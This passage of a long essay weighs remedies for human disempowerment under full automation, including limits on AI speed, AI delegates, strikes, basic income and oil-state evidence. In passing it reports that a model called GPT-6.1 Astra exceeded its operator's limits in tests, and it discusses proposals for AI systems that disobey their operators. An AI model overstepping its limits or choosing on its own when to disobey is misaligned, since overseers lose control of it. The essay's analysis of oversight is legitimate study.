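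The persuasion experiments tested a version of the idea. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, roughly as human debaters did. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words in under a second. The limited AI made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Coaching alone had only narrowed the AI's large advantage.

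But the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and the experiment did not limit how many conversations it could have. A country has a few dozen people who debate at that level, and they can only work so many hours a day. A company could run a million copies of the AI, each within the experiment's limits. An effective limit would therefore have to cover the number of conversations as well as their speed.

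The same limit would restrict AI far more in production. If the owner of a company like Anthropic employed 1,000 full-time reviewers who spent ten seconds on each decision, they could check about 58 million decisions a month. A company whose AI made a billion decisions a month would have to cut that number by about 94% for people to review them all. The owner could ask reviewers to check only important decisions, as banks require a second signature on large payments. But the owner would need a reliable way to identify them, and the AI could still change a good deal through thousands of small decisions between reviews.

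Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. Every limit means giving up something valuable, and the more people have to give up, the harder they will try to get round it. If one country adopted strict limits alone, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least say. Under public ownership, there would be no private shareholders trying to get round the rules, but ministers who want growth, patients who want shorter waits and rival states would still try. Slower systems would be most useful for decisions about the AI itself and about elections, where a few weeks' delay does little harm and a mistake could be hard to undo.

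### AI delegates

In case people cannot keep up with AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and act fast enough to compete. A reader of Beren's essay argued that faithful AI would end the trouble between owners and managers. In his version of the aristocracy's story, if the aristocrats had held half the capital, half of all industrialists and workers would have been devoted to enriching them, and they would have stayed in charge.

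Delegates would be best at monitoring the company, since they could read every record it released. The work would take each citizen almost no effort, so a hundred citizens with delegates could do what none of them had a reason to do alone.

AI delegates would only be as independent as their suppliers, though. Suppose a company's report hides a dangerous change, and each delegate has a 20% chance of missing it. If all the delegates are copies of one model, they will tend to miss it together, so the chance that nobody finds out is about 20%. If citizens use five models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Real models share training data and methods, so their mistakes would overlap and the true chance would lie somewhere between these two figures. If a public owner supplied both the delegates and the systems they monitor, it would be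 close to 20%.

Delegates are less helpful for forming a view. Someone who has little time to think and asks her delegate how to vote may gradually come to want what it recommends. It would then represent her views perfectly, but she would have done very little to form them. People could guard against this by deciding on their aims together before asking a delegate how to achieve them.

Delegates can make corrections only as far as the law and the technology allow. They would give citizens real control if the fund's rules let them inspect records and cast binding votes, and if the company's computers could not run without periodic approval by such a vote. If delegates could only write complaints, managers could use AI to answer them.

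### Machines as allies

In *Rising With the Robots*, the media scholar Christopher Cox questions why people should want to dominate machines. He thinks people usually see autonomy as one party's power over another, so every gain for machines looks like a loss for workers. This view suits employers because it sets workers against machines and each other. Cox proposes that people and machines share autonomy, and that the way an economy organises work determines how much each has.

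Cox builds on the Italian Marxist Mario Tronti, who argued that workers can exist without capital but capital cannot exist without workers. Tronti's "strategy of refusal" was for workers to stop production by declining to cooperate. Cox would include machines in the refusal because he sees them as fellow workers that capital has programmed to serve its aims.

Cox wrote the essay about the struggle for socialism and does not offer it as an answer to gradual disempowerment, but it is relevant to that problem. After full automation, people could no longer stop production by striking, but machines could. An alliance with the machines would give people back the leverage they had lost.

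For that to work, the machines would sometimes have to disobey their operators. If people trained them when to disobey, whoever did the training would have control. Cox describes a proposal by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff to take AI away from capital, own it collectively and retrain it on collective values, which does not depend on machines taking workers' side. If the machines decided for themselves when to disobey, people would depend on their judgement. GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its operator's limits in tests, but nobody has suggested that it did so to help workers. Cox also holds that machines have no ideology except what capital puts into them. If so, they have no more reason to side with workers than with anyone else.

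*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* expresses a similar hope without the socialism. It uses Beren's example of the aristocracy to suggest that people and AI systems could share power peacefully, as the old landowners came to share it with other classes. When a reader made a similar argument in a comment on Beren's essay, one reply was that whoever took over from people might not include them in its moral circle, especially if people themselves did not seem to care. English landowners had an advantage because their successors were fellow citizens with the same needs.

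A public owner could still benefit from a modest version of Cox's idea, in which its AI systems would refuse a short list of orders, such as stopping a district's dividends without a court ruling or interfering with vote counting. These refusals would restrain those in power somewhat as the soldiers in Petrograd did when they refused to fire. But managers with access to the systems' training could remove the refusals in about a weekend, much faster than the tsar could have retrained a regiment, so the citizens would have to keep that access from the people they were trying to restrain.

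## Is a secure income enough without the power to withhold work?

AI systems that refused certain orders would be doing something people have usually done themselves, most often by stopping work. Some writers on the left worried about people losing the power to refuse years before AI safety researchers did. They were debating basic income, and most of them did not expect full automation.

### A wage paid by the state

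Frederick Harry Pitts, who studies work at the University of Bristol, and Ana Dinerstein, a sociologist at the University of Bath, argue in *Postcapitalism, Basic Income and the End of Work* (2017) that post-work writers misunderstand the wage. In their view, a wage keeps people alive and able to work again, rather than rewarding them for work they have done. People have to accept it because they own nothing that would let them live without money. A basic income would change who pays them but leave them in the same position, and the owners of everything else would keep what they had.

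The state would also be harder to fight than an employer. A cleaner who wants a raise can bargain through a union, go on strike or find another employer, and the law treats her and her employer as two parties to a contract. If her income comes from the state, she has no contract to renegotiate and no other payer to turn to, and the state commands the police. Pitts and Dinerstein sum up the result as "Class conflict destroyed, only state power remains." In an article in The Conversation, they and a colleague wrote that basic income might free people from employment but would make them more dependent on money and the state.

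Their example of how a government might use this power comes from India, where Narendra Modi's government floated a basic income in an economic survey. It would have paid each person at most an average month's wage per year, but still cut absolute poverty by about 20%. The government would have funded it partly by ending subsidies for food, water and farm supplies. The plan was affordable only if a quarter of the population got nothing, and because the payments would have gone through compulsory biometric identity cards, officials could have chosen whom to exclude. India did not adopt the plan, so the example shows why such a scheme might appeal to an authoritarian government, but not that one has abused it.

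Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument about a state that hands out the wealth AI produces. But Pitts and Dinerstein blame the payment for the loss of bargaining power, while Kulveit and colleagues blame automation, because unions lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers.

As Srnicek and Williams argued, strikers with a basic income could hold out longer. But they would lose their leverage once machines could do their jobs, whether or not the state was paying them. So Pitts and Dinerstein seem wrong to blame the payment for the loss of bargaining power. They are right, though, that someone who lives entirely on a state payment has little protection against the state.

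Dinerstein and Pitts also make a different forecast from the safety researchers. In their 2021 book *A World Beyond Work?*, they call imminent full automation "far from likely" and a weak basis for a political programme.

### Basic income as a lever

Helen Hester, Srnicek's co-author on *After Work*, and Will Stronge, research director of the think tank Autonomy, defended the post-work writers in a reply to *From Post-Work to Post-Capitalism?*, a journal version of the argument. Hester and Stronge (2020) complained that the paper treated two books, one by Srnicek and Williams and one by the journalist Paul Mason, as if they represented all post-work writing. It left out Kathi Weeks, whose 2011 book *The Problem with Work* made the term "post-work" popular this century and also dealt with unpaid work in the home. It also reduced the programme to basic income plus automation, whereas Hester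 and Stronge think most post-work writing ultimately aims for a shorter working week.

They describe basic income as "a lever, rather than an endpoint". People would receive it alongside wages and public services, and could demand more from their employers because they had less to fear from losing a job. Hester and Stronge list four post-work books and say that none of them really envisages a near future without paid work in which the state supplies all incomes.

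This is a good answer as long as employers still need people, but not after full automation. Hester and Stronge wrote their reply in 2018 and 2019 and were not trying to answer the disempowerment argument. But Srnicek and Williams made full automation the first of their four demands, so critics can fairly ask what would happen if they got it.

### Roadblocks in Argentina

Pitts and Dinerstein do not want people to depend on wages either. They would rather people organised to win resources from the state and decided together how to use them. Their main example is Argentina, where unemployment rose from 6% in 1991 to 18% in 1995. When the government privatised the state oil company, only 5,600 of its 51,000 workers kept their jobs. By 2001 more than a third of the people in the oil town of General Mosconi were out of work.

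Former oil workers there founded the Unemployed Workers Union, which blocked roads until the state gave it resources. The state paid benefits of about £30 a month per person, which the union distributed to unemployed people willing to do community work. They repaired schools and hospital rooms, ran soup kitchens and visited the sick. By 2005 the union was managing as many programmes as the town council. It also got people hired by blocking access to workplaces, and once enough of its members had jobs inside, they could stop production as well.

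These people had lost their jobs but still had leverage because a town and its industry needed the road. Their case is a better counterexample to the safety argument than anything in the dispute over basic income. An automated economy would still have roads, ports and power lines, and people could still block them. But the roadblocks worked partly because the police who might have cleared them were human and the government had to worry about how clearing them would look. A state with automated police and a favourable press would have less to worry about. The Argentine state also paid the benefits largely out of taxes on other people's work and spending.

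### Learning to act together

The philosopher Joonas Martikainen has a different reason for thinking that people need work. In *A Brave New World in the Making* (2023), he argues that fully automated luxury communism, the programme that Bastani made famous, is a political dystopia. He says its supporters see productive work as mere drudgery, and that by giving it up they also give up "the root of radical democratic agency". People would end up with private luxury under central rule, without the shared idea of a good life that he thinks democracy depends on. He considers this an extreme version of the neoliberal order that the programme is meant to replace.

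Work might have this effect because it makes people deal with each other. Twenty people in a hospital laundry, for example, have to agree on who works at Christmas, and they find out which of them can argue with a manager without losing their temper. If the hospital cuts their night pay, they already know how to organise, whereas people who collect dividends at home may never have met.

Martikainen and Kulveit et al. both expect that people could be comfortable and still have little say. Kulveit et al. think this would happen because rulers would no longer need anything from the public. Martikainen worries that the public would lose the ability and the wish to govern itself, which could happen even under rulers who were eager to please. His problem may be easier to solve, since people also learn to cooperate in tenants' associations, churches and football clubs, and pensioners stay politically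 active long after retiring. But most pensioners spent decades at work first, so nobody knows how well clubs would keep people able and willing to govern themselves without work.

Sweet (2026), in *Is Fully Automated Luxury Communism Desirable?*, notes that critics have mostly asked whether luxury communism could work, and joins more recent critics in asking whether people should want it. The disempowerment argument is also about whether people should want it, because it assumes the machines do everything their owners hoped.

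### Who makes what the income buys?

Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist at Brown University, thinks a basic income can fall short even before anyone loses influence, because it is worth only what it can buy. In *Post-Work Socialism?* (2022), he imagines a society of a billion people that produces enough food, housing, clothing and medical care for 800 million. Prices rise until the basic income no longer covers everyone's basic needs, and some people have to work to make up the difference. Each person can receive the income without conditions, but society can pay it only if enough people work.

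Gourevitch asks why people would still work. Societies get people to work through economic compulsion, a sense of duty or extra pay. Post-work writers want a basic income to end the compulsion and a weaker work ethic to end the duty, so only extra pay remains. He expects this pay would have to be very high, and that the supply of nurses and farm workers would rise and fall with people's changing tastes.

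Machines could solve this problem if they did the necessary work, but Gourevitch doesn't think they can. He argues that nobody can fully automate teaching, health care or childcare, and that farming and construction will need people for a long time yet. Automation also creates new tasks, such as monitoring and repairing the machines. He also says that "we cannot automate automation", because people still have to decide together what to automate. His claims about childcare and construction still look strong. The claim about automating automation looks weaker now that AI agents do some of Anthropic's research and engineering, though people there still set the priorities.

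If full automation came anyway, it would end the shortage in his example and remove most of his argument against basic income. His point that the income has a hidden condition would still hold. Today the condition is that millions of people go to work. After full automation, it would be that whoever runs the machines keeps them running for everyone. That would be less secure, because a few managers could change their minds more easily than anyone could replace or intimidate millions of workers.

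Gourevitch would have everyone share the necessary work under a democratic plan and accept it as a duty, which might cut the working day to four hours. He adds that nobody would be forced to work, because others would step in for anyone who stopped. This is an attractive account of freedom, but it would weaken small strikes. If ten nurses walked out over a bad decision and ten others took their shifts, the planners would lose nothing. People could still stop the planners if almost everyone refused to work, so they would keep their leverage only if they could act together in very large numbers.

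### Poland, 1980 to 1989

In communist Poland, workers officially owned industry but had no safe way to refuse work. The 1952 constitution gave power to the working people of town and country, and the state owned nearly all industry on their behalf. In practice, the communist Polish United Workers' Party chose the managers, set wages and prices, and ran the official trade unions. Workers had jobs and cheap food, which amounted to a modest income right, but they had almost no control rights.

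Polish workers had no legal veto over meat prices, but for a while in the 1970s strikes gave them something like one. In December 1970 the government raised food prices, and soldiers and police killed more than forty people when they put down protests in the Baltic ports. The Party replaced its leader, and in February 1971 the new one cancelled the increase after textile workers in Łódź went on strike. In 1976 the government announced another increase and withdrew it within a day because of strikes.

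When meat prices rose again in July 1980, strikes spread across Poland. On 14 August workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike, partly to demand the return of Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator the yard had fired five months before she was due to retire. Two days later the managers agreed to reinstate her and raise pay. Many strikers began leaving, but Walentynowicz and others persuaded some to stay, because smaller workplaces that had struck in sympathy would otherwise have faced the authorities alone. Workers from across the region formed a joint committee and drew up 21 demands, beginning with independent trade unions. By the end of the month the committee represented more than 700 workplaces.

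On 31 August Lech Wałęsa, an electrician who led the strike, signed the Gdańsk agreement with a deputy prime minister. The government accepted independent unions and the right to strike, and promised higher pay, more free Saturdays and limits on censorship. In return, the strikers accepted the Party's leading role in the state and endorsed social ownership of the means of production. They already had that ownership on paper, but they still wanted the right to strike.

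The new union, Solidarity, soon had about ten million members in a country of 36 million, roughly a million of them Party members. It used its leverage to demand that employees' councils run state firms and appoint their directors. In July 1981, staff at the state airline LOT stopped work for four hours after the government refused to accept the director they had elected. In September, parliament passed a compromise that gave the councils some of the powers Solidarity wanted.

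The government ended all this by force. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led the Party, the government and the army, imposed martial law. The police interned about 5,000 people in the first days, and the authorities put major industries under military discipline, which made refusing to work like disobeying a military order. Strikes still broke out in about 200 workplaces. Police shot nine miners dead at the Wujek coal mine, and the strikes were over by the end of December. Parliament formally banned Solidarity in October 1982.

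The state still needed soldiers and police to do this, and enough of them obeyed. The government had prepared for possible refusals that autumn by keeping conscripts in the army two months longer than planned, because they had been drafted before Solidarity existed and their replacements might have been members.

Martial law stopped the strikes but did not repair the economy. Poland's debt to Western lenders grew from about $25 billion in 1981 to about $40 billion by 1989. The government needed more credit, and the United States lifted the last of its sanctions only in 1987, after Poland had released its political prisoners. New strikes in the spring and summer of 1988 pushed the Party towards talks, which ran from February to April 1989. The settlement made Solidarity legal again and allowed free elections for 35% of the seats in the lower house and every seat in a new Senate. In June Solidarity's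 candidates won all the seats open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. By September a Solidarity adviser, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, led the government.

Polish industry belonged to the state throughout these two decades, but workers gained great influence when they could stop production together and lost much of it when the army prevented them. This is strong evidence that ownership in the people's name does not by itself give people control. Supporters of collective ownership can fairly reply that the Party was the real owner and that Benanav's elected boards would be nothing like it. But any public owner has managers, and the Poles found no way to correct theirs that worked as well as the strike.

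How much Poland's strikes would have achieved without other pressures is harder to judge. In 1989 the government also needed Western credit, and it could no longer count on Soviet troops, because Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that he did not want to use them. The Catholic Church sheltered the opposition throughout. These other pressures must have mattered a great deal, because the strikes of 1988 were much smaller than those of 1980 but led to a much bigger change. Poland therefore can't show that people are helpless if they have no work to withhold. It also doesn't show that rulers who need people will always give way, since Jaruzelski held on for more than seven years after sending in the army.

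The shipyard's later history is closer to what the safety researchers describe. After 1989, governments that included former Solidarity leaders opened the economy to the market, and the yard went bankrupt in 1996. Its workers could still strike, but by then the yard could not build ships profitably, so a stoppage cost the owners little. Full automation would put nearly all workers in that position, even in fast-growing industries.

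### What could take the place of the strike?

When crane drivers stop work, the cranes stop, and no court or minister has to agree. Most proposed substitutes for this power work only if someone else enforces them.

A legal veto is the most familiar of these. In Germany, employees elect works councils, and an employer may not introduce technology that monitors staff without the council's consent. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The law forbids the councils to call strikes, so a right to consent can work day to day without them. A similar law could stop a public fund from cutting its dividend, or a government from automating its police, unless citizens agreed in a referendum. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar rules, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own.

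But German courts enforce the councils' rights in a country where trade unions can strike and judges are human. The Gdańsk agreement was also a formal promise, but the Polish government kept it for less than sixteen months, until it was ready to use force. Legal vetoes would protect people well against ordinary managers who cut corners, but poorly against a government that had stopped obeying the courts.

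Engineers could build the requirement for human approval into the machines. Suppose the computers that run a country's AI systems need a fresh code every month, and the code works only if 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens each supply their part of it. If the managers cut the dividend, 401 citizens could shut the system down by not supplying their parts. This is the closest legal or technical substitute for a strike. Its main weakness is that whoever designs the computers could build in a way around the code. Citizens would also hesitate to shut the system down, since they would be switching off their own hospitals and incomes. Strikers lose pay too, but a strike at one shipyard leaves the rest of the country running, so the approval system would need separate codes for separate services.

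The number of people whose consent is needed also matters. The Polish police interned 5,000 people, about one in 2,000 of Solidarity's members, and the union survived underground. Interning a tenth as many people would remove an entire citizens' assembly of 500. A small assembly would also be easier to bribe, or to win over with the kind of AI persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Choosing members by lot, replacing them often and keeping their votes secret would help.

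Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and institutions that keep serving people even when the economy no longer needs them. They acknowledge that this settles little, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Computing power instead of cash

Dividends like those Alaska pays its residents from oil wealth give people money, but nothing that the payer needs. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an alternative he called universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs an advanced AI model, which they could use, sell or give away. If computing hardware became the scarcest input in the economy, as Growiec and colleagues expect, people would again hold something that producers could not do without.

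How much leverage this gave citizens would depend partly on how their share was set. A fixed amount of computing capacity, like a fixed payment in a growing economy, would soon be so small a share of the total that no one would notice if citizens withheld it, so they would need a fixed percentage instead.

The location of the computers would also matter. A data centre's operator could suspend a person's account as easily as a minister could stop a dividend. Computers in people's homes would be much harder to take away, especially if there were a million of them, although a government could cut off the electricity and small computers would struggle to run the largest models.

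People would also need something to live on while they held out. A citizen whose only income came from renting out her computing capacity would have to rent it out every month to eat, just as Marx's workers had to sell their labour. If she also had a basic income, she could withhold her capacity for as long as she liked. Basic income could then serve as the lever that Hester and Stronge describe, because people would again have something to withhold. Cash and computing power together would therefore protect people better than either alone.

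Drago and Laine favour spreading AI widely for similar reasons. They want developers to concentrate on AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and individuals to control the systems they use, so that ordinary people stay worth employing for longer. They also want stronger democratic institutions. They worry most that spreading powerful AI to everybody would give it to people who want to cause a pandemic or attack a power grid. They therefore want societies to build defences against such disasters first, partly so that governments have less reason to put all advanced AI under central control.

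It is unclear how long AI that assists people would continue to depend on their work. A system that helps a lawyer draft contracts also records which drafts she rejects, and its developer could use those records to train a system that drafts without her. Tools that assist people may therefore be more useful for delaying their replacement than as a permanent arrangement.

### Necessary people and unnecessary work

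These remedies create a dilemma for post-work politics. Srnicek and Williams want governments to subsidise machines that replace workers, while Kulveit and colleagues would subsidise some human work. A city with £1 million to spend on cleaning its offices could buy robots, as Srnicek and Williams would like, or pay forty cleaners to do the same job, which many of them would gladly give up.

Subsidizing human jobs might not give workers much leverage. An employer with cleaning robots in storage could replace striking cleaners as soon as it charged the robots. People are necessary only where no machine is ready to replace them, so keeping them necessary would mean banning machines from some jobs or never building them. That would cost far more than a subsidy, and in most jobs it would protect very little of workers' power, since a government can tolerate dirty offices for a long time.

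A society could instead reserve for people the few jobs in which a refusal would matter most, and automate the rest. The reserved jobs might include soldiering, policing, judging, counting votes, and controlling the power supply and the training of AI systems. If a society of 100 adults needed six full-time posts of 35 hours a week for this, sharing the 210 hours equally would give each adult just over two hours of work a week.

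Most post-work writers could probably accept two hours, particularly those who share Hester and Stronge's view that shorter hours are the real aim. Gourevitch would get his shared duty, though much less of it than he expects, and Martikainen would get a place where citizens still had to work together. Anyone who wants all work to be voluntary would have to give that up, because the arrangement fails if too few people take part.

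The harder problem is that nobody can learn to be a judge or run a power station in two hours a week. A smaller group would have to do these jobs for years, and they would hold the leverage. Soldiers in Petrograd used it to help the crowd, soldiers in Poland used it to help the government, and armies in many countries have used it to take power for themselves. Choosing people by lot and replacing them often would spread the leverage more widely, but those people would be less skilled. That might be acceptable in a polling station, but it could be dangerous in an army, because a neighbouring state with automated weapons would have no reason to accept the same handicap.

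## What happened where states had wealth without needing their citizens' work?

No government has yet run an automated economy, but many have relied on oil revenue. An oil field earns a lot of money with few workers, and in most producing countries the state owns it on the nation's behalf. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has about 75,000 employees in a country of more than 30 million people. Drago and Laine had such countries in mind when they coined the term "intelligence curse".

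The two readings of full automation lead to different expectations about oil states. If ownership decides how people fare, public ownership of the oil should have served citizens well. If governments listen to people mainly because they need their work and taxes, citizens of oil states should have less say than people in similar countries without oil, even if they receive plenty of money.

### Why rulers share power

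The sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to war. Kings needed men, money and food for their armies, and because their subjects could hide, refuse or rebel, bargaining was often easier than force. In return for what they gave, subjects got assemblies and courts, and much later pensions. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 a war with the Scots left him short of money and he had to summon it again.

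A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and takes little from its citizens' work, so it has less reason to bargain with them. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book on the Arab world. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) gives Beblawi's definition, in which the income comes from foreigners and goes straight to the state, and only a few people help to earn it while the rest share in spending it. Luciani argued that a government that hands out money instead of collecting it will face fewer demands for representation.

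Around 1910, Kuwait's ruler raised taxes, and the leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and crews. He withdrew the taxes to get them back. Once oil money arrived a few decades later, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' payments. The political scientist Jill Crystal describes a bargain in which the merchants gave up their claim to a say in government in return for a share of the new wealth. They stayed rich but could no longer get a tax withdrawn by leaving.

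The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. Suppose the poor can seriously threaten to revolt in only one year out of ten, and a revolution would win them 2 units a year. If the elite paid them 10 units in the dangerous year and nothing in the other nine, they would average only 1 unit a year and would do better to revolt. The elite could promise to pay in the quiet years too, but the poor would not believe it, because the elite would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because they can then vote themselves benefits every year. Earl Grey, whose government widened the British electorate in 1832, said he wanted to prevent a revolution.

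On this account, the vote is most valuable to people who will soon be unable to threaten those in power, as would be true of workers shortly before full automation. But a government can take the vote back by force, and it holds off partly because a coup is risky and expensive. Oil money makes it easier to pay for loyal troops and for benefits that keep people quiet.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

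Ross was the first to carefully test across the world whether relying on oil makes countries less democratic. He scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997, and measured how far each country's score depended on its oil exports five years earlier. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the country's previous score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of it.

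Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and most of its earnings go to private growers. The damage was also greater in poorer countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovered oil worth $10 billion a year, Ross predicted a loss of 0.93 points over five years if income per person had been $800, but 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

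Ross was less successful at showing why oil had this effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy. Harsh taxes did cause revolts there, mostly in the countryside. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce.

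Comparisons between countries can mislead if the countries differ in ways nobody has measured. Saudi Arabia has been a monarchy since it was founded, and it might have remained one without oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Ross admitted in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison for 53 countries that had relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight countries and advance in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They found no sign of a resource curse in their statistical models either.

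Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that a country's own past is not enough of a comparison. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 while the scores of countries without oil rise from 30 to 60, its own history looks like progress, but oil may have held it back. They also argued that most of those two centuries could reveal nothing about oil, because no country produced as much as $100 worth per person until 1918 and only four did in 1949. Using the data that Haber and Menaldo had collected, they calculated how likely a country was to become democratic in any one year:

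| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

If its odds were the same each year, an undemocratic country would have had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic in the 22 years after 1980 without oil, and about 29% with it. Oil also harmed democracy in a version of the 2011 model, which compares countries with their own past, revised to let oil's influence change in the early 1980s. The size of this effect is much less certain. A large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

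Andersen and Ross suggest that oil began to help dictators stay in power because governments nationalised it, which should worry supporters of public ownership. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The people of Libya and Iraq therefore became, in name, the owners of their oil shortly before it began to help keep their rulers in power. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, and the price of oil also rose steeply in those years. If they are right, this history is evidence against public ownership under a dictator, but it is weak evidence about public ownership where the public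 already controls its government.

Researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the whole pattern comes from a set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, which others have mistaken for a worldwide rule. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers are perhaps further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, but they find substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Ross (2015) called the evidence on that point robust in a review of the field.

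Nobody has shown that oil generally brings down existing democracies. Timor-Leste has funded most of its state budget from petroleum since soon after independence in 2002, and its voters have replaced the government several times. It is a poor country, so wealth does not explain this. Its governments needed very little from citizens but still left office when voted out, which suggests that law and conviction can help keep governments accountable, a role Kulveit and colleagues attribute to governments' dependence on their citizens.

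Oil money can still change how a democracy works, as Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, a study of about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A 1997 law distributes offshore oil royalties by a formula based on well location, world oil price and population. Mayors cannot influence any of these, and the wells are too far out to sea to create local jobs, so the money is distributed almost at random. It helped mayors win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. There, mayors hired more public employees, spent more on administration and their campaigns, and increased voter turnout. They used the money to buy support because they still needed votes, so voters kept some leverage, though many seem to have given it up in exchange for municipal jobs.

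### Do people watch tax money more closely?

The rentier theory also claims that citizens watch their government if they pay for it, but not if they live on its money. Experiments can test this more directly than the history of whole countries can.

Laura Paler ran an experiment with about 1,900 people in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia. She led a randomly chosen group to think of the district's budget as their own tax money, and others to think of it as a windfall from sources such as natural resources. Those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against politicians. The difference was smaller when people also learned how the government had spent the money. That is encouraging for a public fund, since publishing accounts is much easier than restoring taxes on work.

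Jonathan Weigel studied Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where hardly anyone had ever paid a formal tax. Collectors went door to door in a random selection of its 356 neighbourhoods to register property and ask for payment. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, against 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points, or nearly a third, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an assessment of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, so people weren't doing it just to be polite to the researchers.

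Only about one owner in nine paid, so payment alone cannot explain the demand for a voice. Being registered may have convinced people that the state was worth talking to. In experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people who felt that public money belonged to them were more willing to punish leaders who misused it, and that they could feel this about oil revenue and foreign aid as well as taxes. If that holds more widely, common ownership could keep citizens attentive, provided they felt that the machines belonged to them.

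A government that wanted attentive citizens after full automation could pay everyone a dividend of 1.2 units and tax back 0.2. This might keep people interested in the budget, but it would give them no leverage, because a citizen who refused to pay the tax would just receive 1 unit instead. In Kananga, by contrast, owners who refused to pay kept money that the government could not raise any other way. The experiments are therefore much more relevant to Martikainen's worry that people would lose the habit of governing themselves than to the worry that rulers would stop needing them.

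### Norway

Norway, the favorite example of defenders of public ownership, shows that a democracy can own a vast source of income without losing control of it. The state takes most of the profit from the country's oil and gas through a 78% tax and its own holdings. It puts the money into a fund that invests abroad, and successive governments have followed a guideline on how much to spend each year, now 3% of the fund's value. Parliament debates that spending along with the rest of the budget.

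Norway was already a democracy when companies found its first big oil field in 1969. It had had an elected parliament since 1814, governments that answered to it since 1884, and votes for all adults since 1913. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whose account Bhavnani and colleagues summarise, argued that these institutions kept politicians from spending too fast and limited the scramble for favours. Norway was also rich enough already that its government had no pressing need for new revenue. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

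Norway has not tested what happens when a state no longer needs its people's work, though. Its government would be in serious trouble within days if every worker stopped. Income tax, social insurance contributions and a 25% value-added tax on most purchases fund most of the budget. Norway's public fund is the largest in the world, but it is far too small to replace wages. It held about 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or some 3.5 million for each resident. Spending 3% of that a year would give each resident about 107,000 kroner, roughly a seventh of average full-time pay.

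Norway's example supports one part of the left's case, because it shows that a public owner can keep control rights over an enormous asset when courts, auditors and an opposition are already in place. It also supports the advice to settle ownership early, since Norway's rules were easier to write before anyone had grown rich under other rules. It doesn't show whether the courts and auditors would have lasted without taxes on wages to fund them.

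### The Gulf monarchies

The monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula come closer to the situation that worries the safety researchers. Their governments get their revenue largely from oil and gas that they own, and most don't tax citizens' wages. *Position* claims that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is about right for Venezuela, where a 2021 university survey found roughly three quarters of the population in extreme poverty, after an economic collapse in which oil production fell steeply.

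The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Output per person in 2024 was about $35,000 in Saudi Arabia and $20,000 in Oman, and life expectancy in both is close to 80 years. Output per person overstates what families receive, because the state keeps much of the oil income. A United Nations commission for the region has estimated that about one in seven citizens is poor in Saudi Arabia and one in ten in Oman, by national standards. Citizens of both countries also have free schools and hospitals, subsidised housing and energy, and good chances of a government job.

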